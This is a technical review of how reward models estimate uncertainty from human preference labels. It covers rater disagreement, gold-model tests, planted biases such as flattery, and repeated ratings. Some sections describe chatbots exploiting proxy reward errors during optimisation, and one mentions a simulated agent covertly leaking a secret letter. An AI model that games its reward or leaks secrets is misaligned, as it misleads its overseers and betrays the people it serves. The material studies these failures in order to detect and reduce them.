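The method was tested on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with at least 50 human labels each. Its estimates of human disagreement became more accurate as k rose, with a clear gain beyond two labels. The pictures whose uncertainty it classed as mostly epistemic showed things at odd angles or closely cropped, but people recognised them easily. Those it classed as mostly aleatoric were largely blurred or ambiguous, and annotators had in fact disagreed about them.

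These tests assume that the labels are independent draws from the same pool of raters. Suppose every comparison splits the raters evenly, but the second rater sees the first one's choice and copies it 40% of the time. The two labels now differ in 30% of comparisons instead of 50%, and the formula gives a spread of 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10. A model that predicted every share correctly would then appear to miss real differences between comparisons. Taking the two labels from different pools causes the opposite error. If 90% of the first pool and 10% of the second prefer A, the labels differ 82% of the time and the spread comes out at −0.16. This error is at least detectable, because a variance can't be negative.

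### Ranking uncertainty methods by regret

With many labels per item, researchers can estimate the share of people who would choose each label and measure a model's error against it directly. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) does this for fourteen uncertainty methods, including ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. Its criterion is regret, which is how much the model's expected loss exceeds that of predicting the true label distribution. For example, if a model predicts 50%, its expected squared error is 0.25 whatever the true share is. If the true share is 50%, no prediction could do better, so the regret is zero. If the true share is 80%, predicting 80% would have an expected loss of 0.16, so the regret is 0.09.

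Paplhám and colleagues discarded items in order of reported epistemic uncertainty and tracked the average regret of those that remained. Regret falls quickly if the uncertainty estimate is good. They used CIFAR-10H, eight other image collections with several labels per picture (together called DCIC), and APPA-REAL, in which people guess ages from photographs of faces. They ranked methods by this test and compared the ranking with those from three more common tests.

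| Test compared with regret | What it rewards | Rank correlation, CIFAR-10H | Median rank correlation, DCIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detection | Flagging inputs unlike the training data | 0.18 (similar images), 0.04 (very different ones) | 0.21 |
| Active learning | Choosing the items whose labels most improve the retrained model | 0.18 | −0.06 |
| Selective prediction | Abstaining where the expected loss is high | 0.96 | 0.81 |

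The regret rankings from two training runs on CIFAR-10H correlated at 0.93, so chance variation between runs doesn't explain the low figures. A method can therefore rank near the top on a popular benchmark and near the bottom at identifying its own errors about the label distribution.

The high figures for selective prediction are weaker evidence than they seem, because on most of these datasets the items with high loss also had high regret, so the two tests were likely to give similar results. Loss and regret matched less closely when the researchers trained on the full label distributions, because the models made fewer avoidable errors and more of the remaining loss came from real disagreement among annotators. On one collection of tree photographs, the correlation between the rankings by loss and by regret fell to 0.25.

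Banerjee and colleagues did not test whether their ensemble contradicts the labels more often where its heads disagree. This test would be a form of selective prediction. An ensemble could pass it if its heads disagreed more on contested comparisons, where any prediction will often contradict a single label, even if their disagreement identified none of the ensemble's own mistakes.

### Preference data with several raters

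Annotators probably disagree more about which response is better than about photographs of trees. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports about 63% agreement between annotators on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. If that holds for two independent raters from one pool, d is 0.37. With the two responses in random order, p̄ is 0.5, so the spread of true shares is 0.25 − 0.185 = 0.065. A model that predicted every share exactly would still leave 0.185 of the 0.25 variance in a single label unexplained, or about three-quarters. Because so much of the loss is irreducible, high loss is likely to be a poor guide to high regret.

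Two public datasets keep several judgements per item. MultiPref has 10,000 comparisons with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 with three to five. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that raters diverged on about 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, after leaving out cases in which raters had only slight preferences. In the samples of these disagreements that they examined by hand, the most common cause was length, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Vague prompts, formatting and taste were also common causes.

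Ordinary reward models did not detect these disagreements. Zhang and colleagues treated a small gap between two scores as a sign that raters would disagree, and computed how often a comparison that divided raters had a smaller gap than one they agreed on. Guessing gives 0.5. Models with a single score per response got between 0.40 and 0.49, including two large ones then among the best available. Training on every individual label instead of the majority vote made almost no difference. This is surprising because a Bradley-Terry model that fits an even split of labels should give the two responses nearly equal scores. The models had not learned which comparisons divide raters, an ordinary error in predicting labels.

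Models that output a mean and a variance, or a distribution over ratings, did better, at 0.55 to 0.65. Part of the remaining gap arises because four raters give a noisy measure of disagreement in the whole pool. If the pool is evenly split, all four will still agree by chance one time in eight, and if 90% of the pool prefers A, at least one of the four will prefer B 34% of the time.

Wang and colleagues trained a model that draws many random scores for each response instead of computing one. They compared these draws with the several human ratings of each response in HelpSteer2. For helpfulness, 37.6% of the predicted distributions had separate peaks when the ratings were within a point of each other, and 63.2% did when the ratings included both low and high scores. Separate peaks were therefore more common where people disagreed, but they also appeared often where people roughly agreed.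 On helpfulness, the predicted distributions were closer to the human ones than a single average distribution applied to every response. On correctness, the average distribution was closer on two of three distance measures.

Results on other kinds of human ratings are similar. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), the predicted variance had a rank correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.45 with the actual variance across three datasets. Models that predicted the whole distribution of ratings often did better than models trained to predict only the variance. A rank correlation doesn't measure whether predictions are too high or too low overall, so a model can rank items well and still underestimate disagreement on all of them. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) therefore uses both the correlation and a direct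 comparison of the predicted and actual distributions.

A good correlation with rater disagreement supports an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, but it is no evidence for an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which should be low when the model correctly predicts that raters will split evenly. If an ensemble's standard deviation rises with rater disagreement, contested comparisons may be harder to learn, or the ensemble may be measuring aleatoric uncertainty instead. The two-label formula could distinguish these explanations, and MultiPref already has the labels needed to apply it.

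### What a split among raters can mean

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Its developer asks students whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most students come from richer families and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. Family income is hidden context, the paper's term for anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input.

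Suppose that 80% of the students are from richer families and lose one point of value by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain ten. The average effect is a gain of 1.2 points, yet 80% of the labels go against the grant. Collecting a million more labels would not change that split, because it comes from differences between students. Each student knows what they want, and a developer who asked about family income could predict every answer.

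Siththaranjan and colleagues designed reward models that output such a spread. They state that it is not meant to capture uncertainty from limited data and need not shrink even with infinite data. They tested the models on HH-RLHF, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. For models trained on one kind of judgement, the text explained 89% (helpfulness) and 77% (harmlessness) of the estimated variance in value. The share fell to 53% for models trained on both kinds without labels to tell them apart, because the raters' answers to different questions had widened the spread.

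A developer who treats this spread as doubt and penalises it may do good or harm. On prompts written to provoke harmful answers, scoring each response by a pessimistic value from its distribution cut the rate at which one model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one from 32.1% to 13.4%. There, the disagreement between the helpfulness and harmlessness raters was a useful warning. In the grant example, the same rule would count the one-point loss to richer students but leave out the ten-point gain to poorer ones, so the information would be lost again.

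The labels also do not show that a split reflects lasting differences between people. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) consider a comparison that divides raters 50 to 50. Half the raters may firmly prefer A and half B. Each rater may instead waver between the two from one moment to the next. Or all of them may think the responses equally good and pick one only because they have to choose. If each rater gives one anonymous label, all three situations produce the same data, however many raters take part. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test based on such labels must be wrong at least half the time in one of the situations it is meant to distinguish.

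If raters are wavering, the right response is to average their labels. If they have firm but different preferences, it is to tailor answers to the user, and if they see a tie, it is to let them express no preference. Offering that option would also reveal the ties, and asking the same rater twice would separate firm preferences from wavering. Saravanan and colleagues checked their results only on simulated data, but their proof sets a limit on what the two-label formula can do. The formula separates a model's ignorance of the split from the split itself, but it can't show how much of the split comes from wavering, firm differences or ties.

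### When all raters make the same mistake

Some disagreements arise because one rater notices an error and another doesn't. Zhang and colleagues found errors in the responses behind 14% of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. These splits are useful warnings, but they work best for errors that are easy to see. Suppose raters choose the flawed response unless they spot the flaw. If each rater has a 50% chance of spotting it, all four raters will choose the flawed response only 6% of the time. If the chance is 5%, they will do so 81% of the time, and the dataset will show high agreement on that comparison.

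Two or three of fifty raters would probably spot the harder flaw, but their votes would look like those of two or three raters who just prefer shorter answers.

In the debt example, suppose that no rater notices the missing interest and everyone chooses the long answer that praises the plan. The labels would be the same if the plan were sound. For a group of such comparisons, p̄ is 1 and d is 0, so the measured spread and the disagreement among raters are both zero. A model that gives the flattering answer a 100% chance of being chosen is k-th order calibrated for every k and has zero regret against the label distribution.

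## Tests in which the experimenter supplies the truth

Labels cannot reveal a mistake that all the raters share, so studying such mistakes requires another source of right answers. One option is for the researcher to choose a scoring function, treat it as the truth, generate labels from it and train reward models on those labels. The researcher can then calculate the error in every score and check whether the reported uncertainty is large where the error is large.

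What these tests show about values depends on how the labels relate to the declared truth. In most of the experiments, the labels are correct except for random noise. In a few, what the learner sees differs consistently from the truth. An uncertainty estimate can account well for random noise and still miss every consistent error.

### An oracle in place of raters

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) hoped to use uncertainty to reduce the number of labels needed. Their training data consisted of about 93,000 human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Each member of their ensemble started as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new, randomly initialized scoring layer. They then trained each member's whole network on its own random half of the comparisons.

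On the human labels, the ensemble's probabilities were well calibrated, and larger models and more data improved the calibration. But the uncertainty did not help with active learning. Gleave and Irving let the model choose which 4,096 comparisons to label, under three rules. One picked the comparisons whose predictions were closest to 50%, and another picked those on which the ensemble's members disagreed most. The third drew one member at random and picked the item that member gave the highest reward. Over five training runs, none of the rules did significantly better than choosing at random.

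This could have happened because the variance was a poor estimate of epistemic uncertainty, because the rules used it badly, or because all the comparisons were about equally informative. The human labels could not show which explanation was right, so Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full human dataset, called it the oracle, and treated its probabilities as the truth. If the oracle gave summary A a 70% chance of being preferred, they drew a label that favoured A with 70% probability. They trained new ensembles on some of these artificial labels and measured the error on each comparison as the KL divergence between the oracle's probabilities and the ensemble's. This error is the regret used in the tests with many labels per item, but with logarithmic loss instead of squared error.

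The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was about 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, the highest value found. If we picked two comparisons at random and guessed that the ensemble made the larger error on the one with higher variance, we would be right about 58% of the time with three members and 62% with 42, compared with 50% by chance. These percentages assume that variance and error are jointly normal after rescaling.

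So an ensemble can have well-calibrated probabilities and a standard deviation that only weakly predicts its errors. Calibration tests on held-out labels did not rule this out, and it happened here even under easy conditions, where every label came from the oracle that defined the truth.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. Extrapolating from their results, they suggest that ensembles of thousands of models might be good enough. This seems optimistic, because much of the rise from 0.25 to 0.36 may come from reducing noise in the variance estimate, and little of that noise is left to remove. For normally distributed scores, the estimate's relative error is 100% with three members and 22% with 42. Gleave and Irving studied only one task, with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, so the 0.36 figure may not hold for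 current reward models. Anyone with a large preference dataset could repeat the test.

### Gold reward models under optimisation

Researchers now usually call a model in the oracle's role a gold reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one to measure overoptimisation because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. Their gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, or proxies, on these labels, then optimised a chatbot against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

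One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n responses and the proxy picks the one to keep. The KL divergence from the original chatbot is then log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on such things as the size of the proxy. The gold score rises until d = α/2β and then falls, although the proxy's own score keeps rising.

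Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used this setup to test uncertainty penalties. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. They trained ensembles of five proxies on gold labels for 46,000 prompts. In some runs they flipped a random 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They then compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

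In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the minimum and the variance penalty prevented overoptimisation, with or without flipped labels. The mean prevented it only when the labels were clean. Compared with the average result for a single proxy, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. Without an ensemble, the KL penalty had to be 20 times larger, which significantly reduced performance.

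When Coste and colleagues trained the chatbot on the mean score of proxies that had learned from flipped labels, the variance among the proxies increased by about 2.5 times. With the variance penalty, it increased by only about 20%. The chatbot trained on the mean had apparently found responses that some proxies overrated and others did not, and the penalty discouraged it from doing so.

This is evidence that the variance was useful, but only indirect evidence that it tracked error. A variance penalty can help on average even if variance and error are as loosely related as Gleave and Irving found. Coste and colleagues also chose the KL penalty and the weight on the variance using the gold score, which a developer working with real people would not have. However, most reasonable weights on the variance worked well.

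A later study, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), had less encouraging results. It trained a gold model of 8 billion parameters and proxies of 0.8 to 2.7 billion. Reinforcement learning against ensembles of four proxies still led to overoptimisation. As training went on, more of the chatbot's responses contained wording unlike anything in the proxies' training data. A proxy agreed with the gold model on about 58% of comparisons involving these responses, compared with 76% for more familiar ones. Dai and colleagues suggest that several proxies can overestimate the same unfamiliar response, a problem Eisenstein and colleagues described in 2023. The variance between proxies would then be small for the responses whose errors the chatbot was exploiting.

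Even when a gold model supplies the correct labels, a proxy reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs only partly predicts what will happen in training. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models, flipping a different share of the labels for each, and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. They then measured how much a chatbot lost by training on a proxy instead of on the gold model. The rank correlation between the proxy's accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 in best-of-n sampling and 0.61 in reinforcement learning. Proxies with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results.

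### When the labels come from the truth

All of these experiments assume that, apart from random noise, the labels come from the function that defines the truth. If 25% of the labels are flipped at random, the response that the gold model scores higher is still more likely to be labelled better in every pair, so a reward model that predicted the label probabilities perfectly would also rank every pair correctly. The design therefore makes label-prediction error and value error coincide, and more labels reduce both. In the debt example, most raters were wrong, which random flips can produce only if they affect more than half of the labels.

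Random flips also imitate human disagreement only on average. With 25% of labels flipped, two raters would differ on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of comparisons, almost exactly the rate in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. But they would be equally likely to differ on every comparison, whereas real raters disagree more on some than on others. Because no comparison is more contested than another, the test would not catch an estimator that confuses contested comparisons with unfamiliar ones. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that gold models are more consistent than people.

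The gold model is also a reward model, with its own faults. Gao and colleagues and Coste and colleagues both used gold models trained on human preferences. If the people who gave those preferences overrated long answers, the gold model probably does too, and a proxy with the same bias is counted as correct. Random noise in the gold scores is a separate problem. Afrin and Shihab prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) that this noise cannot be distinguished from an error shared by the whole ensemble.

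An experimenter can avoid the gold model by writing down the process that generates the labels. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, built three artificial worlds of this kind, about the acceptance of research papers, companies defaulting on debt, and an AI agent that may be leaking a secret letter. In the third world, the agent gives each report a name of 16 random letters. With probability one-half, it replaces the letter in a certain position with the secret one. Suppose an auditor knows that the secret is one of m letters and finds one of those m letters in that position. This was bound to happen if the agent leaked the secret, and had a probability of m/26 if it did not. The probability of a leak is therefore

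1 / (1 + m/26) = 26/(26 + m),

which is 76% for m = 8.

The language models under test read each case as a short memo in plain English and give a probability, which the researchers compare with the exact one. The researchers can also use the known probabilities to check the tests themselves. With a few labels per case, a predictor could closely match the distribution of label counts and still be much further from the distribution of the true probabilities. More labels narrowed the gap, as the theory of higher-order calibration implies. On another common measure, calibration error within subgroups, even the true probabilities had a positive error in every finite sample, purely by chance.

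*ProbabilityBench* supplies exact probabilities for outcomes, which people's preference labels never do. But it has no separate standard of value. The model estimates how likely a committee is to accept a paper, and nothing in the artificial world determines whether the committee should.

Experimenters who know the truth can also detect errors unrelated to raters. Johnson and colleagues' ensemble was confidently wrong where all its members had underfitted a curve, and Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) found the same with ten small neural networks in *Position*. Regularisation, which pushes a model towards simpler fits, kept the networks from following the sharp bends in one part of the curve. The ensemble counted the resulting errors as aleatoric noise, although the data there contained almost none.

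Jiménez and colleagues then trained 200 networks, using 20 fresh datasets and ten random starts for each. These networks varied more than the ensemble's members, which were all trained on the same data and differed only in their random starts. The five proxies in Coste and colleagues' ensembles also shared all their labels, so their spread leaves out the variation that comes from using different data. An experiment with biased labels therefore needs a comparison run with unbiased ones. Otherwise the experimenter may blame the raters for errors the model would have made with unbiased labels.

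### A reward that leaves out the lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulation in which what the learner sees differs systematically from the truth. An engineer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. She forgets about lava, but her reward function still works well on the training map, which has none. The true reward, which only the experimenters know, penalises lava, and lava covers 5% of the test map.

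Their method treats Alice's stated reward as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she is more likely to write a reward if it makes the robot behave well, by her true standard, on the training map:

P(stated reward | w) ∝ exp(β · E[w·φ]).

Here w lists the true value of each terrain, φ counts how much of each terrain the robot crosses when it follows the stated reward, and β measures how good a designer Alice is. Bayes' rule converts this formula into a probability for each possible w. Since the training map has no lava, the lava count is zero for every reward Alice could write, and the value of lava drops out of the formula. The range of plausible values for dirt and grass narrows, but the range for lava stays as wide as before.

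The robot draws a sample of possible rewards from this distribution and plans for the worst of them. If it planned for their average, the uncertainty would have no effect. It avoided lava much more reliably than a robot that took Alice's reward literally. This remained true when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. Both robots did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

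The uncertainty was therefore high where the stated reward was wrong, even though Alice never mentioned lava. But her error was an omission, so the method only had to remain uncertain about what her evidence did not cover. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

Raters who choose the flattering debt answer do supply evidence, but it is misleading. Suppose, similarly, that the training map had included lava and Alice had mistakenly rewarded it. To simplify, suppose also that the robot makes one choice, between a lava square and a dirt square, and that her reward always sends it over the lava. Before her reward is taken into account, the method gives even odds to lava being one point better or one point worse than dirt. Under one of the paper's approximations, her reward changes the odds that lava is better to e^β to 1. With β = 5,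 the method would assign a 99.3% probability to lava being better.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic bias in the designer to future work. They also say that their method cannot be expected to work unless the rewards it initially considers include one close to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on their method, still assumes that the stated reward is approximately optimal in the training environment.

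### Planting a bias in the labels

To study misleading evidence, the experimenter has to corrupt the labels in a known direction. *ABC-Align* (2026) gives a simple recipe. Each response is a list x of 20 random numbers, and its true reward is a weighted sum of them, w·x. A biased teacher labels the responses using the weights w + μv, where v is a random unit vector and μ sets the strength of the bias.

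Unlike random noise, the teacher's errors depend on the angle between its weights and the true weights. If the teacher always chooses the response it scores higher, it contradicts the true ranking on a share of pairs equal to that angle divided by 180°. The true weights typically have a length of about √20, or 4.5. If μ is also 4.5 and v is perpendicular to w, the angle is 45° and the teacher gets 25% of the pairs wrong, the same share that Coste and colleagues flipped at random.

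When a linear reward model learns from randomly flipped labels, its weights approach the direction of w as the labels accumulate, and its ranking errors disappear. When it learns from the biased teacher, its weights approach w + μv, and it still ranks 25% of the pairs wrongly. In both cases, the disagreement among ensemble members shrinks towards zero.

Researchers have also planted biases to study annotation. In a drug study simulated in *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), an AI annotator misses 3% of the positive cases among treated patients and 30% among untreated ones. The annotator is highly accurate overall, but if half the patients in each group were truly positive, it would report positive rates of 48.5% for treated patients and 35% for untreated ones. The drug would seem to have a 13.5-point effect when it had none.

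*AltRA-Test* (2026), which concerns language models as judges, simulates annotators with personal biases and a bias that several of them share. The distinction matters for reward models because personal biases that point in different directions largely cancel out in a large pool of annotators, but a shared bias does not.

The experimenter can plant a realistic bias. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons between summaries and produced a model that copied the opening sentences of the article. The researchers thought that raters under time pressure had preferred copies because copying was a quick sign of accuracy. The experimenter could also plant a bias caused by raters' shared working conditions, the subject of *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*.

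### An experiment to separate the two kinds of uncertainty

These ingredients are enough for a direct test of whether a reward model's uncertainty rises where a known bias acts. The experimenter chooses a true reward r* and a feature g that might sway the raters, such as how much a response flatters the user. The simulated raters choose A with probability

σ( r*(A) − r*(B) + μ[g(A) − g(B)] ),

where μ is positive on some topics and zero on the others. The experimenter also varies the number of labels per topic independently of the bias. This matters because a model should be uncertain wherever labels are scarce, whether or not they are biased.

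Suppose B is truly one point better than A, A is one unit more flattering, and μ = 2 on the biased topics. Unbiased raters then choose A 27% of the time and biased raters 73%. The table gives the standard error of the estimated gap between the two rewards and how far that estimate typically is from the true gap. The standard error is roughly the spread a good ensemble should have.

| Raters on this topic | Number of labels | Share choosing A | Spread of a good ensemble | Typical error against the truth |
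|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 10,000 | 27% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Unbiased | 20 | 27% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Biased | 20 | 73% | 0.50 | 2.06 |
| Biased | 10,000 | 73% | 0.02 | 2.00 |

On the unbiased topics, the ensemble's spread matches its error. A gold-model experiment contains only such topics, so the ensemble could score perfectly in one. The topic with 10,000 biased labels separates the two kinds of uncertainty, because uncertainty about the labels should be low there and uncertainty about values should be high. On that topic, however, the ensemble's spread is almost 90 times smaller than its error.

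The experimenter knows both the label-prediction error and the value error exactly. The most informative result would be how strongly the reported uncertainty correlates with the value error among comparisons with equally small label-prediction error. A control run should use randomly flipped labels, with the same share contradicting r*, to check whether the uncertainty responds to any kind of wrong label.

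Another run should use identical labels but treat r* + μg as the truth. In this run, the simulated people value flattery, and their labels accurately reflect this. A method that uses only the labels must give the same uncertainty in both runs, although the uncertainty should be high when the raters are biased and low when they are not. To get both right, the method needs other information, such as the time each rater spent or a few labels made with more care.

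An assumption about how raters go wrong can produce an interval that contains the correct value without showing whether the raters are biased. Suppose a method assumes that flattery shifts raters' choices by an unknown amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5. On the topic with 10,000 biased labels, the labels show a gap of one point in favour of A, and the method reports a true gap of 1 ± 3, which includes the correct value of −1. It would attach the same ± 3 to the topics with unbiased raters and to people who really value flattery, and more labels would not narrow it, because the researcher set the width by choosing the standard deviation. The initial range of values determined the robot's uncertainty about lava in the same way.

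The method's developers should therefore not know which bias it will be tested on. If they developed it using a bias towards length, the experimenter could test it on flattery or on copied opening sentences. The experimenter should also count false alarms, because a method that assigns equally high uncertainty to every flattering answer has not detected where the bias affects the reward.

### From simulated raters to people

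If a method passed this test on several kinds of bias that its builders had not seen, its uncertainty would have tracked value error where the labels were easy to predict. No held-out or gold-model test can show this. Passing would be good evidence that the method's extra information, whether rating times or careful labels, can reveal biases of that form and size.

How far this carries over to people depends on whether their biases resemble the simulated ones. In the simulation, each unit of flattery adds the same two points to every rater's judgement on a biased topic. Real raters may like flattery in one conversation and resent it in the next, and a reward model that handles a constant shift well might handle an irregular one badly. Extra information, such as how quickly a rater answers, may also be less reliable outside the simulation. Quick answers can be designed to indicate bias in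 simulated raters, but real raters may answer quickly because they know the subject.

Failure on a planted bias would carry over to real human biases more easily than success. If a method still reports high confidence when the bias is large and constant and the information needed to detect it is available, there is little reason to expect it to detect a subtler bias in people. Developers could use planted biases to screen out such methods with some extra training runs before paying for new human judgements.

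The true reward, r*, is the hardest part of the simulation to transfer to real people. The experimenter decides that flattery belongs to the bias and not to r*, a choice that the man with the debt plan might dispute but simulated raters cannot. If he still wants praise after he understands the interest, one could treat his wish as a bias to correct or as part of what he values, and the simulation offers no way to choose between them.

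Researchers could at least make the planted bias more realistic by measuring it. They could ask raters to judge the flattering answer quickly, and then ask again after explaining the interest to them and giving them time. The change in the raters' choices would estimate μ, assuming the second judgement is closer to what they value.

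## Tests that ask people again

Raters who judge the two debt answers a second time may choose differently. The second choice may be a better guide to what they value, depending on what happened in between. Asking the same person again a few days later measures how stable the answer is, and asking someone else measures how much it depends on the rater. Neither is likely to expose a mistake that most people would make again. Exposing such a mistake requires giving raters more time, a missing fact or an argument they had not considered.

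### The same question a few days later

The largest repeat studies concern moral choices, not AI outputs. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise. In the larger of two experiments, the researchers recruited 82 people and analysed responses from the 52 who gave at least 300 answers.

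On questions where almost everyone chose the same patient, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three contested questions they gave it 86% to 88% of the time. The remaining 12% to 14% understates how often two answers differ, because either one can be the unusual answer. For one contested question, the share of usual answers, s, averaged 86.4%, with a standard deviation across people of 14.4 points. By the same formula as for two raters, 2s(1 − s), two answers from one person would differ about

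2 × (0.864 − 0.864² − 0.144²) = 19% of the time.

Misclicks explain little of this. A pop-up asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in under 2% of trials. They also took longer over their unusual answers (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one question), which suggests they weren't being careless. On the contested questions, people were less consistent when their choices as a whole implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority, so their inconsistent answers look like close decisions.

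Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible comparisons, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement comes from the fitting, since models of a simulated person who followed fixed rules agreed on only 89%.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. Depending on the question, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time. One type of preference model made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people whose answers and fitted models both changed most than for the 147 steadiest. Some participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went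 on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been tired, or may have worked out what mattered to them. A developer should follow the change only in the second case, but the recorded choices could be identical in both.

People may be even less consistent about chatbot answers, though the evidence is thin. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to their own past queries, then repeated the comparisons three days later. In each pair, one answer drew on personal information about them. They favoured the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 57% to 78%, and the true range is wider because there were only ten people. In some of the other 24 comparisons, people may have only changed their rating to "about the same" rather than switched to the other answer. The rate was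 74% where people had first called an answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better", but that gap could be chance in a sample this small.

The paper then excluded the slight preferences from its main evaluation because they were so unstable. This makes the accuracy test cleaner, but it removes the comparisons on which a good uncertainty estimate should be high.

Repeat ratings can be more stable than this. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated them again after a substantial delay. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, perhaps because similarity is easier to judge than preference.

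A rater can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That annotator will pass any repeat test while answering a different question from the one the developer meant. A rater who overlooks the interest in the debt plan on Monday will probably overlook it again on Thursday.

### How many flips do slips explain?

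Suppose raters compare a flattering answer with a corrective one in 1,000 cases, repeat the task a week later, and change 150 of their choices (15%). The simplest explanation is that each rater has a settled preference and picks the wrong answer by accident with some probability e. Two answers then differ when exactly one of them is a slip:

2e(1 − e) = 0.15, which gives e ≈ 0.08.

An 8% slip rate would therefore account for every flip. If these raters slipped only 3% of the time on very easy comparisons, the same rate across all comparisons would produce 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 5.8%, or 58 flips, and leave 92 unexplained. But people probably slip more often on hard comparisons, so the number of accidental flips could be well above 58.

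The direction of the flips also helps show whether slips caused them. A slip is as likely to affect the first answer as the second, so slips should move about as many raters towards the corrective answer as away from it, however many prefer each. If slips caused all of 150 flips, about 75 should go each way, give or take six. If 120 went towards the corrective answer and 30 away from it, slips could explain about 60 (30 in each direction), and the other 90 would need another explanation.

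Asking a third time would also help distinguish slips from lasting changes. If all the flips were slips, about half the raters who flipped would go back to their first answer. If 90 of the 150 flips were lasting changes, only about a fifth would.

We'd expect reflection to cause a lasting shift in one direction, but other things can cause one too. In the debt example, the corrective answer is two sentences long, so raters who were bored by the second session might also move towards it. Balanced flips don't prove that nobody reflected, since equal numbers of people may have changed their minds in opposite directions.

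How researchers choose the items can also create a misleading pattern. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. The more they had disagreed at first, the more their scores changed. They may have reconsidered the difficult texts, but very large disagreements are often partly accidental, so second scores would tend to be less extreme even if nobody reconsidered anything. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the items before they see the first answers.

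In the reading records reported in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), rereading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, while going back and forth between the two responses was more common among those who disagreed. An annotator who changes an answer after rereading may be correcting a mistake, and one who keeps switching between the responses may be undecided.

Ghafouri and colleagues tried to sort changed answers by cause. They took 44 cases from PRISM in which an annotator had scored the same response at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator had scored a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attributed 25 of the cases to the lack of any real preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot and four to confusion about the task. Only one seemed to reflect a genuine but unsettled view.

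The researchers relied heavily on what each response was about to sort the answers, which is reasonable, but they could not have sorted them from the scores alone. A greeting gives people little to have a preference about, while a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" can seem balanced one day and evasive the next. The percentages apply only to inconsistent answers, because the sample contained no others.

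### Asking someone else

If a second rater disagrees with the first, the developer needs a reason to trust the second one more, and the obvious one is expertise. For *BigCodeArena* (2025), two experienced programmers re-judged 470 comparisons between pieces of AI-written code after running the code. They agreed with the original votes 80% and 86% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (83%). On this evidence, replacing the crowd's votes with one expert's would have given the developer different labels without making them clearly better.

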